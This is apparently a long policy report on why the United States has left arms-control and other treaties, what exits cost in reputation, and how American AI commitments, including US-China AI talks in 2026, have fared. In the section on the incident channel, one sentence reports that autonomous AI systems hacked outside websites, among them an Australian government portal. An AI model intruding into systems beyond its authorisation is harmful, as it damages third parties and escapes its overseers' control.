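International evidence only partly supports the idea that right-wing governments like treaties less. Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, collected ratification dates for 350 multilateral treaties since the Second World War. Democracies with left-wing leaders ratified faster than those with right-wing leaders, but the difference was large only during the Cold War and negligible afterward. The pattern in American arms control was roughly the reverse. Republican presidents made major treaties with Moscow during the Cold War, and later Republican presidents left them. The two findings do not contradict each other, because ratifying quickly is a different decision from leaving, but the American record seems to reflect the history of the Republican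 Party more than a general rule about right-wing governments.

A change of party does not explain why a Republican president left one treaty and kept others. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Open Skies took effect less than three weeks later, in January 2002, and he stayed in it and the INF Treaty for his whole presidency. He also signed the Moscow Treaty with Russia, which restricted him little. The ABM Treaty forbade a missile defense system that his party wanted.

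### Two presidents

George W. Bush made one of the six withdrawals, and Trump made the other five. Ten presidents have held office since the ABM Treaty entered into force, six of them Republicans. If two of the ten were drawn at random, the chance that both would be Republicans is 6/10 × 5/9, or one third. That only Republican presidents left these agreements is therefore weak evidence by itself that party explains the exits. Most of the evidence has to come from what Republicans outside the White House said and did.

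A list that includes other treaties would not contain only Republicans, since Carter, a Democrat, ended the defense treaty with Taiwan.

American membership in UNESCO has not always followed party lines either. Reagan took the United States out, and George W. Bush, also a Republican, took it back in, partly because UNESCO had reformed and partly because he wanted international support for the war in Iraq. Since then, membership has followed party more closely. Trump left in 2018, Biden returned in 2023, and Trump announced another exit that takes effect on December 31, 2026. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) recounts this history and looks for general causes in withdrawals since 1914.

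Research on withdrawals from international organizations has found that populist and nationalist governments are not systematically more likely to leave. Countries leave more often when their policy preferences have moved away from those of other members and when their power is declining. This is some evidence against blaming the US exits on Trump's style of politics, but Good Authority's *Good to know* explains that the data leave out treaties without a permanent headquarters, such as New START, and executive agreements such as Paris. None of the six withdrawals in the table of exits is from an organization that the data cover.

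Trump's personal role seems to have mattered more for some agreements than for others. Almost any Republican elected in 2016 would probably have left the Iran deal, which no Republican in Congress had supported. Republican leaders were nearly as hostile to the Paris Agreement, though another Republican president might have ignored it without leaving. The INF Treaty is harder to judge. Congress was already paying to develop a missile that the treaty banned, but Trump's administration had decided in December 2017 to stay and press Russia to comply.

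### Changed threats

Governments also leave agreements because the world has changed since they signed. A president of either party could have cited the Soviet collapse and North Korea's missiles as reasons to leave the ABM Treaty, and Russian and Chinese missiles as reasons to leave the INF Treaty.

Such changes explain the Iran and Paris exits much less well, because the president was the main thing that had changed between Obama's last month in office and Trump's decisions to leave. Research on UN voting also suggests that new leaders matter. Bryan Rooney and a colleague found that a change of leader shifted a country's votes in the General Assembly across a wide range of international conditions, according to Old Dominion University.

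A related theory holds that the Soviet threat kept the parties together and that they drifted apart when it disappeared. Myrick's dissertation, *Partisan polarization and international politics* (2021), tested this with speeches in Congress, old opinion polls and a survey experiment about a rival power. She found that the absence of a threat explains little of the polarization, and that Americans tended to respond to a new threat along existing party lines. A new foreign threat would therefore not necessarily make agreements more likely to survive a change of party.

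Obama and Trump faced the same Russian violation of the INF Treaty, but Obama stayed in the treaty and Trump left. Russia's deployment of the banned missile gave Trump a stronger case for leaving than Obama had. The change of president mattered too, because Trump also wanted American missiles to counter China's.

Even a president who had opposed an exit might not reverse it once it was complete. Joe Biden argued against leaving the ABM Treaty when he was a senator in 2001 and against leaving Open Skies when he was a candidate in 2020, but as president he reversed neither withdrawal.

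## How common is withdrawal, and what does it cost the state that leaves?

Governments join treaties far more often than they leave them. In *Damaged Relations* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2023), Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 in the United Nations' treaty records. He found 1,430 withdrawals in the same period and classed 572 as unilateral, meaning that one state left while others stayed bound. That is about one unilateral exit for every 130 ratifications.

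The other 858 withdrawals were coordinated or automatic. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they left the older trade agreement it replaced. Greece gave up several economic agreements in 1981 because it was joining the European Economic Community, which was already a party to them. Counting such cases would make contested exits look two and a half times as common as they are.

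Helfer counted every withdrawal alike and worked from a smaller set of ratifications, which gave him about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications between 1945 and 2004. But only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had lost even one member. The share was 14 percent among treaties from the first five years after the war. Old treaties have had more time to lose members, and foreign ministries also clear out obsolete agreements. In 2003, for example, Australian officials proposed leaving three labor conventions because the conventions no longer served a purpose.

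### Cooperative countries leave treaties too

In the 2022 University of Washington dissertation *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen identified more than 4,800 withdrawals from publicly registered treaties between 1919 and 2019. The countries most likely to leave included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, even relative to the number of treaties they had joined. All four are among the countries most committed to international cooperation, and few governments would call them bad partners.

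Bang-Jensen explains this by distinguishing two motives. In a principled exit, a state leaves because it rejects what the treaty stands for. Some early labor conventions kept women out of certain work in the name of protecting them, and countries with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave them. In a pragmatic exit, a state leaves to escape the consequences of breaking the rules. Bang-Jensen's example is Burundi, which left the International Criminal Court after coming into conflict with it. The number of agreements a country has left is therefore a poor measure of its reliability unless one also knows which ones it left and why.

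States left security agreements less often than economic, labor and environmental ones, so the American exits from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties were more unusual than exits from international agreements in general.

How often the United States withdraws depends on what one counts. Good Authority reports that it has left 18 formal international organizations, the first in 1919, and never more than two in one year. Countries that had left at least one such organization by 2022 averaged about three withdrawals each. The U.S. total is higher partly because the United States belongs to about 90 formal organizations, more than most countries do.

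The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 instances since 1945 in which the United States withdrew its support from an agreement or organization, about two a year. It covers only the United States, so it cannot show whether other powers withdraw less often.

Only six of the 66 international bodies that Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026 are formal intergovernmental organizations. The Center for Global Development notes that some of the others are closer to offices than organizations, and that about two thirds of the 66 do not appear on a comprehensive list of the organizations the United States funded in 2023. Even so, if all six formal exits take effect, the United States will have broken its record of two such exits in a year.

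### Leaving as a way to bargain

According to Good Authority, about two thirds of withdrawals from international organizations were attempts to negotiate changes to the organization, and half of the countries that left later returned. Governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas.

The United States has won concessions by threatening to leave agreements. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. The other members agreed to lower American costs, particularly relative to China's, and he dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. Helfer describes an earlier case in which the United States gave notice that it would leave a convention on airline liability, obtained the changes it wanted and then took back its notice.

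Withdrawing to get better terms works when the other members value the state's participation and the agreement will still exist for it to rejoin. The United States could not have rejoined the ABM or INF treaties as it rejoined the Paris Agreement, because its exit ended them. George W. Bush also did not leave the ABM Treaty to get a better one. So although half of all states that withdraw later return, other governments should not expect the same after an American exit from an arms control treaty.

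### The records of Russia and China

Russia has left fewer famous agreements than the United States but has more often stopped complying while still a member. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, objecting to NATO's expansion and to Western governments' failure to ratify an updated version. It stayed a member for almost sixteen years without allowing the inspections or sharing the data the treaty required. It formally left in November 2023, more than a year and a half after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the NATO members responded by suspending the treaty.

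That same month Putin revoked Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. He said he was matching the United States, which signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. China has also signed without ratifying. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. Russia took this step openly and presented it as a response to American conduct, as it had when it left START II and Open Skies.

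Russia committed its most serious violations without leaving the agreements. It tested and deployed the 9M729 missile while it was still in the INF Treaty, and it suspended New START without withdrawing. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, it promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. It seized Crimea twenty years later without ever announcing that it was withdrawing from the memorandum.

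China has made few notable exits, partly because it accepted fewer limits to begin with. It never joined the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or New START. Schmidt found only two cases among 222 in which a state ignored the notice rules when it left. One was China's departure from the constitution of the International Rice Commission, which required six months' notice. The other was in February 2003, when the United Kingdom gave four days' notice instead of three months before leaving an agreement on visas for refugees.

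The disputes over China concern whether it complies with its agreements. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected its main claim to the South China Sea under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Beijing refused to accept the ruling but stayed in the convention. In 2021 the British government declared that China was continuing to violate the 1984 declaration on Hong Kong, which had promised to preserve the city's way of life for fifty years after the handover. China denies this, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman had said in 2017 that the declaration no longer had any practical significance. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking Xi Jinping's 2015 promise not to steal foreign companies' secrets by hacking, which China also denied.

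Cheating usually hurts a partner more than open withdrawal does, so partners have somewhat less to fear from the American record than from the Russian one. The Iran deal, however, had no notice period to give partners time to prepare for an exit. The Chinese record is harder to compare because China has made fewer arms control promises that other governments could test.

### What other states can do to a state that leaves

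A state that leaves a treaty loses its vote in the treaty's meetings and its seats on the bodies that settle disputes. Helfer illustrates this loss with treaties that the United States never ratified. American delegates could attend meetings of the Convention on Biological Diversity only as observers, and American military officials complained that staying out of the Law of the Sea convention kept them from participating fully in talks on naval transit. The loss matters most in treaties whose members keep making new rules, and less in one like the INF Treaty, which was mainly a fixed ban.

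States that leave treaties are rarely punished. The remaining members have no right under the treaty to punish a lawful exit. They can still cut aid or trade, but each would prefer that another government bear the cost. Powerful states hesitate too. American law allows trade sanctions against countries that defy international whaling limits, including countries that have left the whaling convention. But when Helfer wrote in 2005, the United States had never imposed trade sanctions over whaling, partly because it had more important business with Japan and Russia.

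The exceptions are exits that other governments see as a threat to peace. When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that leaving did not free it from the Security Council's authority. As a permanent member, the United States could veto Council action against itself.

Withdrawal may also harm the organization a state leaves. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that withdrawal seldom causes an international organization to collapse, but that the risk is greater when a founding member leaves. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) observes that some institutions have decayed after the United States left them while others have survived, and he examines whether another country's ability to take the lead partly explains the difference. If another country takes the lead, the United States loses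 influence as well as its vote.

### Theories of reputation

Formal penalties for leaving are weak, so the main cost would have to come from other governments' reluctance to make new agreements with the state that left. Scholars disagree about whether that reluctance exists, which governments feel it and how far it extends.

On one view, a state has a single general reputation. Thomas Schelling, who studied threats and deterrence during the Cold War, argued that breaking one commitment weakens a state's other commitments, including those to governments not involved in the first. If he is right, an exit should make every government that hears of it warier of the state's commitments on every subject. George Downs and Michael Jones argue that a state has separate reputations for different subjects. In that case, the damage should stay mostly within the subject of the treaty.

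Others doubt that past conduct matters much. Daryl Press, who studied how leaders assess military threats, argued that they look at an opponent's current power and interests, not at whether it kept its word before. A related argument is that when two governments' interests diverge, they cooperate less, and eventually one of them leaves a treaty. On this view, cooperation would have declined even without the exit, and the decline should begin before it.

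Schmidt proposes that a government's response to a withdrawal depends on whether it experienced the withdrawal directly. The treaty's other members lose its benefits, have to defend it in public and feel let down, while non-members read about the withdrawal in the news. He therefore expects members to pull back and non-members not to.

| Theory | Who pulls back because of an exit | On which subjects |
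|---|---|---|
| One general reputation | Any government that learns of it | All |
| Separate reputations | Governments dealing with the leaver on the same subject | Mainly the subject of the treaty |
| No independent effect | Nobody, though cooperation may already be falling | None |
| Damaged relations | The treaty's other members | The subject of the treaty, and others if the exit was costly |

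Helfer also expects that when a state belongs to many treaties and seldom leaves one, an exit will harm its reputation about as little as never having joined. He expects repeated withdrawals or refusals to ratify to do about as much harm as a record of violations. In 2005, before four of the five American exits in this history, he cited the United States as an example of such repeated refusals and withdrawals.

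### How Schmidt tested the theories

To test whether exits reduce cooperation, Schmidt measured how often other states ratified treaties that the leaving state already belonged to. He used only the first unilateral exit from each treaty, 222 cases, because one exit makes others more likely and governments that expect more exits may adjust in advance.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, since ratifications rise and fall for many reasons. Schmidt therefore compared the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among non-members, a method called difference-in-differences. He illustrates it with seven imaginary states. State C belongs to three treaties and shares one of them with A and B. Before C leaves that treaty, A and B together make three new ratifications of C's treaties, or 1.5 each, and the four non-members make four, or one each. After C leaves,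 A and B make one between them, or 0.5 each, and the four non-members make two, also 0.5 each. The estimated effect is

(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5

Ratifications slowed in both groups, but they fell by half a ratification more among members. The method attributes this extra fall to the exit, on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount if C had stayed.

That assumption is plausible only if the two groups were alike beforehand. Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had a similar history with the leaving state over the previous four years, including how many of its treaties they had ratified and how much they traded with it. He also matched them on characteristics such as military power, economic power and democracy. Before the exits, the matched groups ratified treaties at similar, steady rates.

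In the seven years after an exit, members ratified on average 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the state that left than comparable non-members did. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and 9.8 percent after four years. Members' ratifications were still below their pre-exit level after ten years. Schmidt found no significant change among non-members.

The effect is modest in absolute terms. A typical treaty in the data has about 25 members, and each had been joining the leaving state in 2.1 treaties a year. At that rate, they would have made about 368 such ratifications over seven years, and the estimate implies that 29 of them did not happen. That is a little more than one treaty per member, out of about fifteen.

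Schmidt repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier and found no fall before the actual exit, which is evidence against the view that exits are only symptoms. The leaving state's own behavior does not explain the result either, because he counted only treaties that state had already joined.

### Which exits cost the most

Schmidt expected a larger effect when an exit directly hurts the other members. Partners lose business or protection when a state leaves a trade or security agreement, but the harm to each partner is smaller or more spread out when it leaves a human rights or environmental agreement. He put 129 exits in the first group and 112 in the second, with some in both because one treaty can cover several subjects.

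Exits of both kinds reduced later cooperation on similar subjects. Exits from economic and security agreements also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment. The effect in the other direction was weak, and there was some sign that it began before the exit. When Schmidt removed the treaties that covered both kinds of subject, the spillover shrank, but exits from economic and security agreements still had some. This is evidence that a state's reputations on different subjects are not completely separate, at least among a treaty's members.

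The effect was also larger for more prominent exits, such as those from treaties with at least twenty members, from the charters of international organizations, or by major powers. A change of leader in the leaving state made little difference, which suggests that electing a US president from the other party would not by itself repair the damage.

Schmidt also studied France, which in 1966 left an agreement on NATO forces stationed on its territory. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials to avoid recriminations, but they were angry. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked Charles de Gaulle whether his order to remove American troops included the dead in military cemeteries. NATO members then joined fewer treaties with France. The decline lasted only until de Gaulle's death in 1970, and ratifications had recovered by 1972.

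The Soviet Union, by contrast, welcomed the French exit because it weakened an alliance against Moscow. The Soviet ambassador said his country would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. A rival's reaction thus depends on whom the broken promise protected, which a count of broken promises does not capture.

### How far the findings reach

Schmidt's data include none of the American withdrawals in this history. He excluded two-party treaties, such as the ABM and INF treaties, because the records rarely show which government ended them and because either government could have caused a later fall in cooperation. The Iran deal was a political commitment, so it was never in the treaty records. The withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and Open Skies came after 2010, too late to be included. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the finding about economic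 and security exits is based almost entirely on economic ones.

The size of the effect also depends on the method. With a more conventional regression, Schmidt estimated a fall of 2 to 3.4 percent, less than half his main figure of 7.9 percent. He also found no clear effect in the regressions for exits before about 1980, and in both methods the effect is most consistent after the Soviet collapse. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

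Ratification counts also miss other ways a government might become more wary. It could sign as many treaties as before but ask for stricter inspections, a shorter term or benefits in advance. Iran, for example, kept negotiating with Washington after 2018 but wanted guarantees first. The lack of a fall in ratifications among non-members therefore doesn't prove that they learned nothing from the exit. Schmidt did find a slight fall among non-members when the leaving state was a major power, so outsiders may watch an American exit more closely than most others.

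If Schmidt is right, Russia should have become more wary than China. Russia was a party to all five agreements when the United States left them, while China belonged only to the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement. If a state instead has one general reputation, both should have become equally wary.

### Surveys in Britain and China

Two experiments directly tested how foreigners react to American politics, though they concerned polarization, not withdrawals. In *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, Myrick (2022) surveyed 2,000 adults in Britain and prompted some of them to think about the division between the American parties. The prompt made them less willing to enter future partnerships with the United States and more skeptical of its global leadership, but it did not lead them to expect Washington to break its existing security commitments.

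The British respondents reacted more to the gap between the parties' policies than to the parties' dislike of each other, which makes sense if they worried that a later president would want different agreements.

Rivals may see this differently from allies. Myrick and Wang (2024), in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, tested the common belief that American division emboldens the country's adversaries. In a survey experiment in China, they made some respondents more aware of polarization and measured attitudes toward Chinese foreign policy. They also used a database of international events to check whether rival governments became more hostile to the United States after the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. They found no robust evidence of emboldening in either test.

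That result is reassuring about aggression but is weak evidence about trust. A Chinese citizen could see no reason for China to act more boldly and still doubt that the next American president would honor this one's promises. The respondents in both countries were also members of the public, who do not negotiate treaties or read intelligence reports. The British finding suggests that exits and polarization could harm the United States without any visible crisis, because other governments may honor the agreements they have but make fewer new ones.

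### What Russian and Chinese officials say

On December 21, 2021, two months before he invaded Ukraine, Putin told his senior military commanders that Russia needed legally binding guarantees against NATO's expansion. He added that even legal guarantees could not be completely reliable, because the United States easily leaves treaties that no longer interest it, and he cited the ABM and Open Skies treaties. He still wanted the guarantees because he considered a binding agreement better than spoken assurances.

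The speech shows why such statements are hard to interpret. Putin was preparing his commanders and the Russian public for a confrontation, and portraying America as faithless helped him do that. But he also weakened his own demand by admitting that what he wanted might not last, an odd thing for a negotiator to volunteer. He may have believed it, or he may have been preparing to dismiss whatever Washington offered.

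Russian officials also have grievances unrelated to withdrawals. In a 2007 speech in Munich, Putin asked what had happened to the assurances against NATO expansion that he said Western governments had given after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Western governments answer that they never made such a commitment in any treaty. Even if the United States had stayed in every treaty it signed, Moscow could still have called it unreliable over NATO expansion.

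Chinese officials often accuse the United States of *huiyue tuiqun*, "tearing up agreements and quitting groups." Fu Cong made the same charge in his 2019 briefing on the INF Treaty, and it helps Beijing present itself to other countries as the steadier power. But when Fu ruled out nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow, he cited the size of their arsenals, not the risk that Washington would leave a deal. If China's government thought American promises were worthless, the risk of withdrawal would have been an obvious reason to give, though Fu may have chosen the argument that would win more sympathy abroad.

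The Soviet cover story for the radar at Krasnoyarsk shows that official statements can be misleading. Historians could compare it with what officials wrote in private only after an internal note became public. For the American withdrawals, the best available evidence of what other governments believe is the risks they have been willing to take.

Iran took the greatest risk when it gave up likely sanctions relief to hold out for a guarantee, which is strong evidence that its leaders meant what they said. Russia's conduct suggests the opposite. It signed the Moscow Treaty soon after Bush gave notice of leaving the ABM Treaty, and it extended New START less than three months after the United States left Open Skies. But both deals required little of Russia, so its leaders could distrust Washington and still find them worthwhile. Putin's 2025 offer to keep New START's limits was for one year,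 which would have ended long before Trump left office.

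## How have American commitments on AI fared so far?

No foreign government has yet given up anything valuable in return for an American promise on AI, so nobody can judge how much other governments trust such promises by what they have risked on them. The promises began in 2023, and the Biden administration made most of the early ones. In January 2025 the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, as it had before all six withdrawals from other agreements.

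### Two promises at home

Two of Biden's commitments did not bind anyone abroad, though foreign governments could read them as a sign of how far Washington would restrain its own industry. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new AI models for dangers before release, use outside experts for some of the testing, and guard unreleased models against theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The promises came with no inspections or penalties. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but Congress has passed no general law of that kind. Trump had nothing to revoke, so the promises formally remained in place, but under both presidents it was up to the companies to keep them.

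Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any model known at the time had needed, and share the results of their safety tests. But the next president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to do so. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

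Republicans argued that the order slowed innovation and misused a law meant for wartime production to regulate software. The order's defenders replied that its reporting requirement affected only a handful of the richest companies. Three days after revoking the order, Trump called for a review of everything agencies had done under it and made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy.

The compulsory part of Biden's AI policy ended with his presidency, but some of the work continued. His administration had created an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies.

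### Promises to other governments

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It lists good practices, such as testing military AI systems thoroughly, training the people who use them and having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of Biden's term, but China had not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision left that out.

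The declaration is a political commitment, and Trump has not publicly withdrawn the American endorsement. He had little reason to, because it does not forbid any weapon. In September 2026 his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A government can expand its use of both and still follow every practice the declaration lists.

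The only commitment written as a binding treaty was the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization where the United States is an observer. The United States signed the convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. The convention requires governments to ensure their own use of AI respects human rights. It exempts national security and lets each party decide how to deal with private companies.

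Signing a treaty only declares an intention to join. Biden left office four and a half months later without ratifying the convention, and Trump has not ratified it either. Democratic presidents also signed the Kyoto Protocol and the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying them, and Republican presidents later rejected both. Trump has not formally renounced the convention, and his January 2026 memorandum on leaving international bodies did not list it.

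Biden made his last AI commitment with China's Xi Jinping on November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, where the two affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise is a sentence in the governments' accounts of the meeting, with no definition of human control and no way to check compliance.

This was probably the Biden promise on AI with the best chance of surviving. Neither government is known to have wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so keeping the promise required no sacrifice. Congress also supported it, and in December 2024 added a policy to the annual defense law that AI should not undermine the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Trump has not disowned the statement, and his officials later claimed a broader version of it.

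### The refusal in Paris

Under Biden, the United States joined declarations at two international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The next summit met in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, safe and environmentally sustainable, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry.

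The refusal ended a short period in which the United States signed such texts, and was largely due to the change of president. But Britain's Labour government refused too, saying the statement was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A Democratic president might also have found the text weak, but would probably have signed it. The refusal was not a withdrawal, since the United States had promised nothing in Paris, and the statement would not have been binding anyway.

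### The September agreement with China

Trump's own commitments on AI began with a visit to Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The first dialogue took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on September 25 and 26 the two governments announced that they had set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

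ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement did not use it. The difference over the name is trivial, but the governments described the same meeting differently within a day of its end.

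Each government therefore published its own text. They released no jointly signed document that defines an incident or says who must report one and how quickly. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification and would not slow AI development in either country. It classes the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid a war neither wants.

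Such measures have a respectable history. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. It led to nuclear risk centers in both capitals in 1987. In October 2016, Obama used it to warn Putin about interference in the American election. But these measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia said it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind.

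An incident channel avoids most of the commitment problem found in arms control. If the United States stopped answering China's calls, China would be back where it was in August 2026, without having dismantled anything. China could therefore accept the channel even if it expected the next president to close it. For the same reason, China's agreement to the channel is weak evidence that it would trust an American promise to limit AI.

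### Is the channel working?

The channel had no published rules when the leaders met again on November 19. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two governments had agreed only "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation were still unclear. That is weaker than the White House's September statement that they had agreed to establish one. On November 10, Bessent had described it as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents.

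*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an investor who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why the answers matter. Autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche argued that if something similar hit sensitive Chinese systems, it would be unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that it was not deliberate.

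It is also unclear whether the second dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed it for November 27 and were preparing for it through the trade talks (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, "The China-US AI Dialogue Begins," 2026). Neither government is known to have announced results. Three days before the planned date, the law scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, "What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?").

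The two militaries' older channels are working better. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defense officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. A separate memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. The AI channel may need more time, since it was only two months old in late November. Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the test is whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements that do not need a president to settle every dispute.

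### The White House accord

On September 29, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, the signers say they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing aspect".

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the government committee that reviews foreign investments argues that the accord falls short of that committee's standards. By law, the committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the accord is none of these. Because it uses the words "believe" and "should", no one can show that a company has broken its word.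 The only firm promise, worded with "will", is that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The official compares the accord to the promises that Biden obtained in 2023, which were also voluntary but more detailed. Five of the six companies had also made those promises, and the sixth, xAI, had only just been founded at the time. So a Republican president used much the same instrument as his Democratic predecessor. This is some evidence that voluntary promises by companies survive a change of the party in power better than rules do, though partly because they require so little of the companies.

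The accord also matters for any deal with China. The U.S. government could keep a promise to limit the country's most advanced AI systems only if it could make the companies that build them comply, and the accord gives it no power to do so.

### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He called this a major achievement of the trip.

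The Chinese account was more cautious. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death"), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems. China had already said in September that AI must stay under human control, so its public position barely changed in Shenzhen. The claim of a new military agreement rests mainly on Bessent's account.

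Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes. That would cover every target a system picks, even for drones that must react in seconds. In the other, neither country may launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Any operation that a general orders would meet that standard, even if machines then chose every target. Neither government has explained which version applies, what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither has published the text of the agreement.

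The softer version would still be worth something. It extends the idea of the 2024 nuclear statement to conventional war, and it came from a president of the other party. If both governments repeat it often enough, officials in each may come to treat a fully autonomous attack as forbidden. But a government could abandon it unnoticed, because outsiders cannot see how a military command uses its software.

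At the same summit Trump rejected international control of AI, saying in his speech that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation or anything else that would hold the technology back (Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News). After the summit he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and at the White House he spoke of "joint guardrails". These statements are consistent if Trump objects to international bodies but accepts arrangements between two leaders. He also said he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", which leaves him free to decide later that a particular rule costs too much.

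Trump tied the relationship to himself and Xi. He told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

The United States and China were also arguing about whether Washington was keeping to their trade truce, which runs until January 10, 2027. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centers in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Washington says the rules close a loophole in its existing restrictions.

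China did not retaliate immediately. On November 24 it extended its own suspension of export limits on several minerals used in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing recognized that different American agencies have "different practices". He seems to have meant that a promise from Trump may not bind the U.S. Commerce Department, even while Trump is president.

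### Their legal weight

None of these promises has had the legal weight of the arms control treaties, which the Senate approved and a president could leave only after six months' notice. The United States has signed one binding AI treaty but has not ratified it. Everything else is a domestic order, a company's promise or a political commitment, and the government could drop any of them without notice.

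| Commitment | Date | Form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
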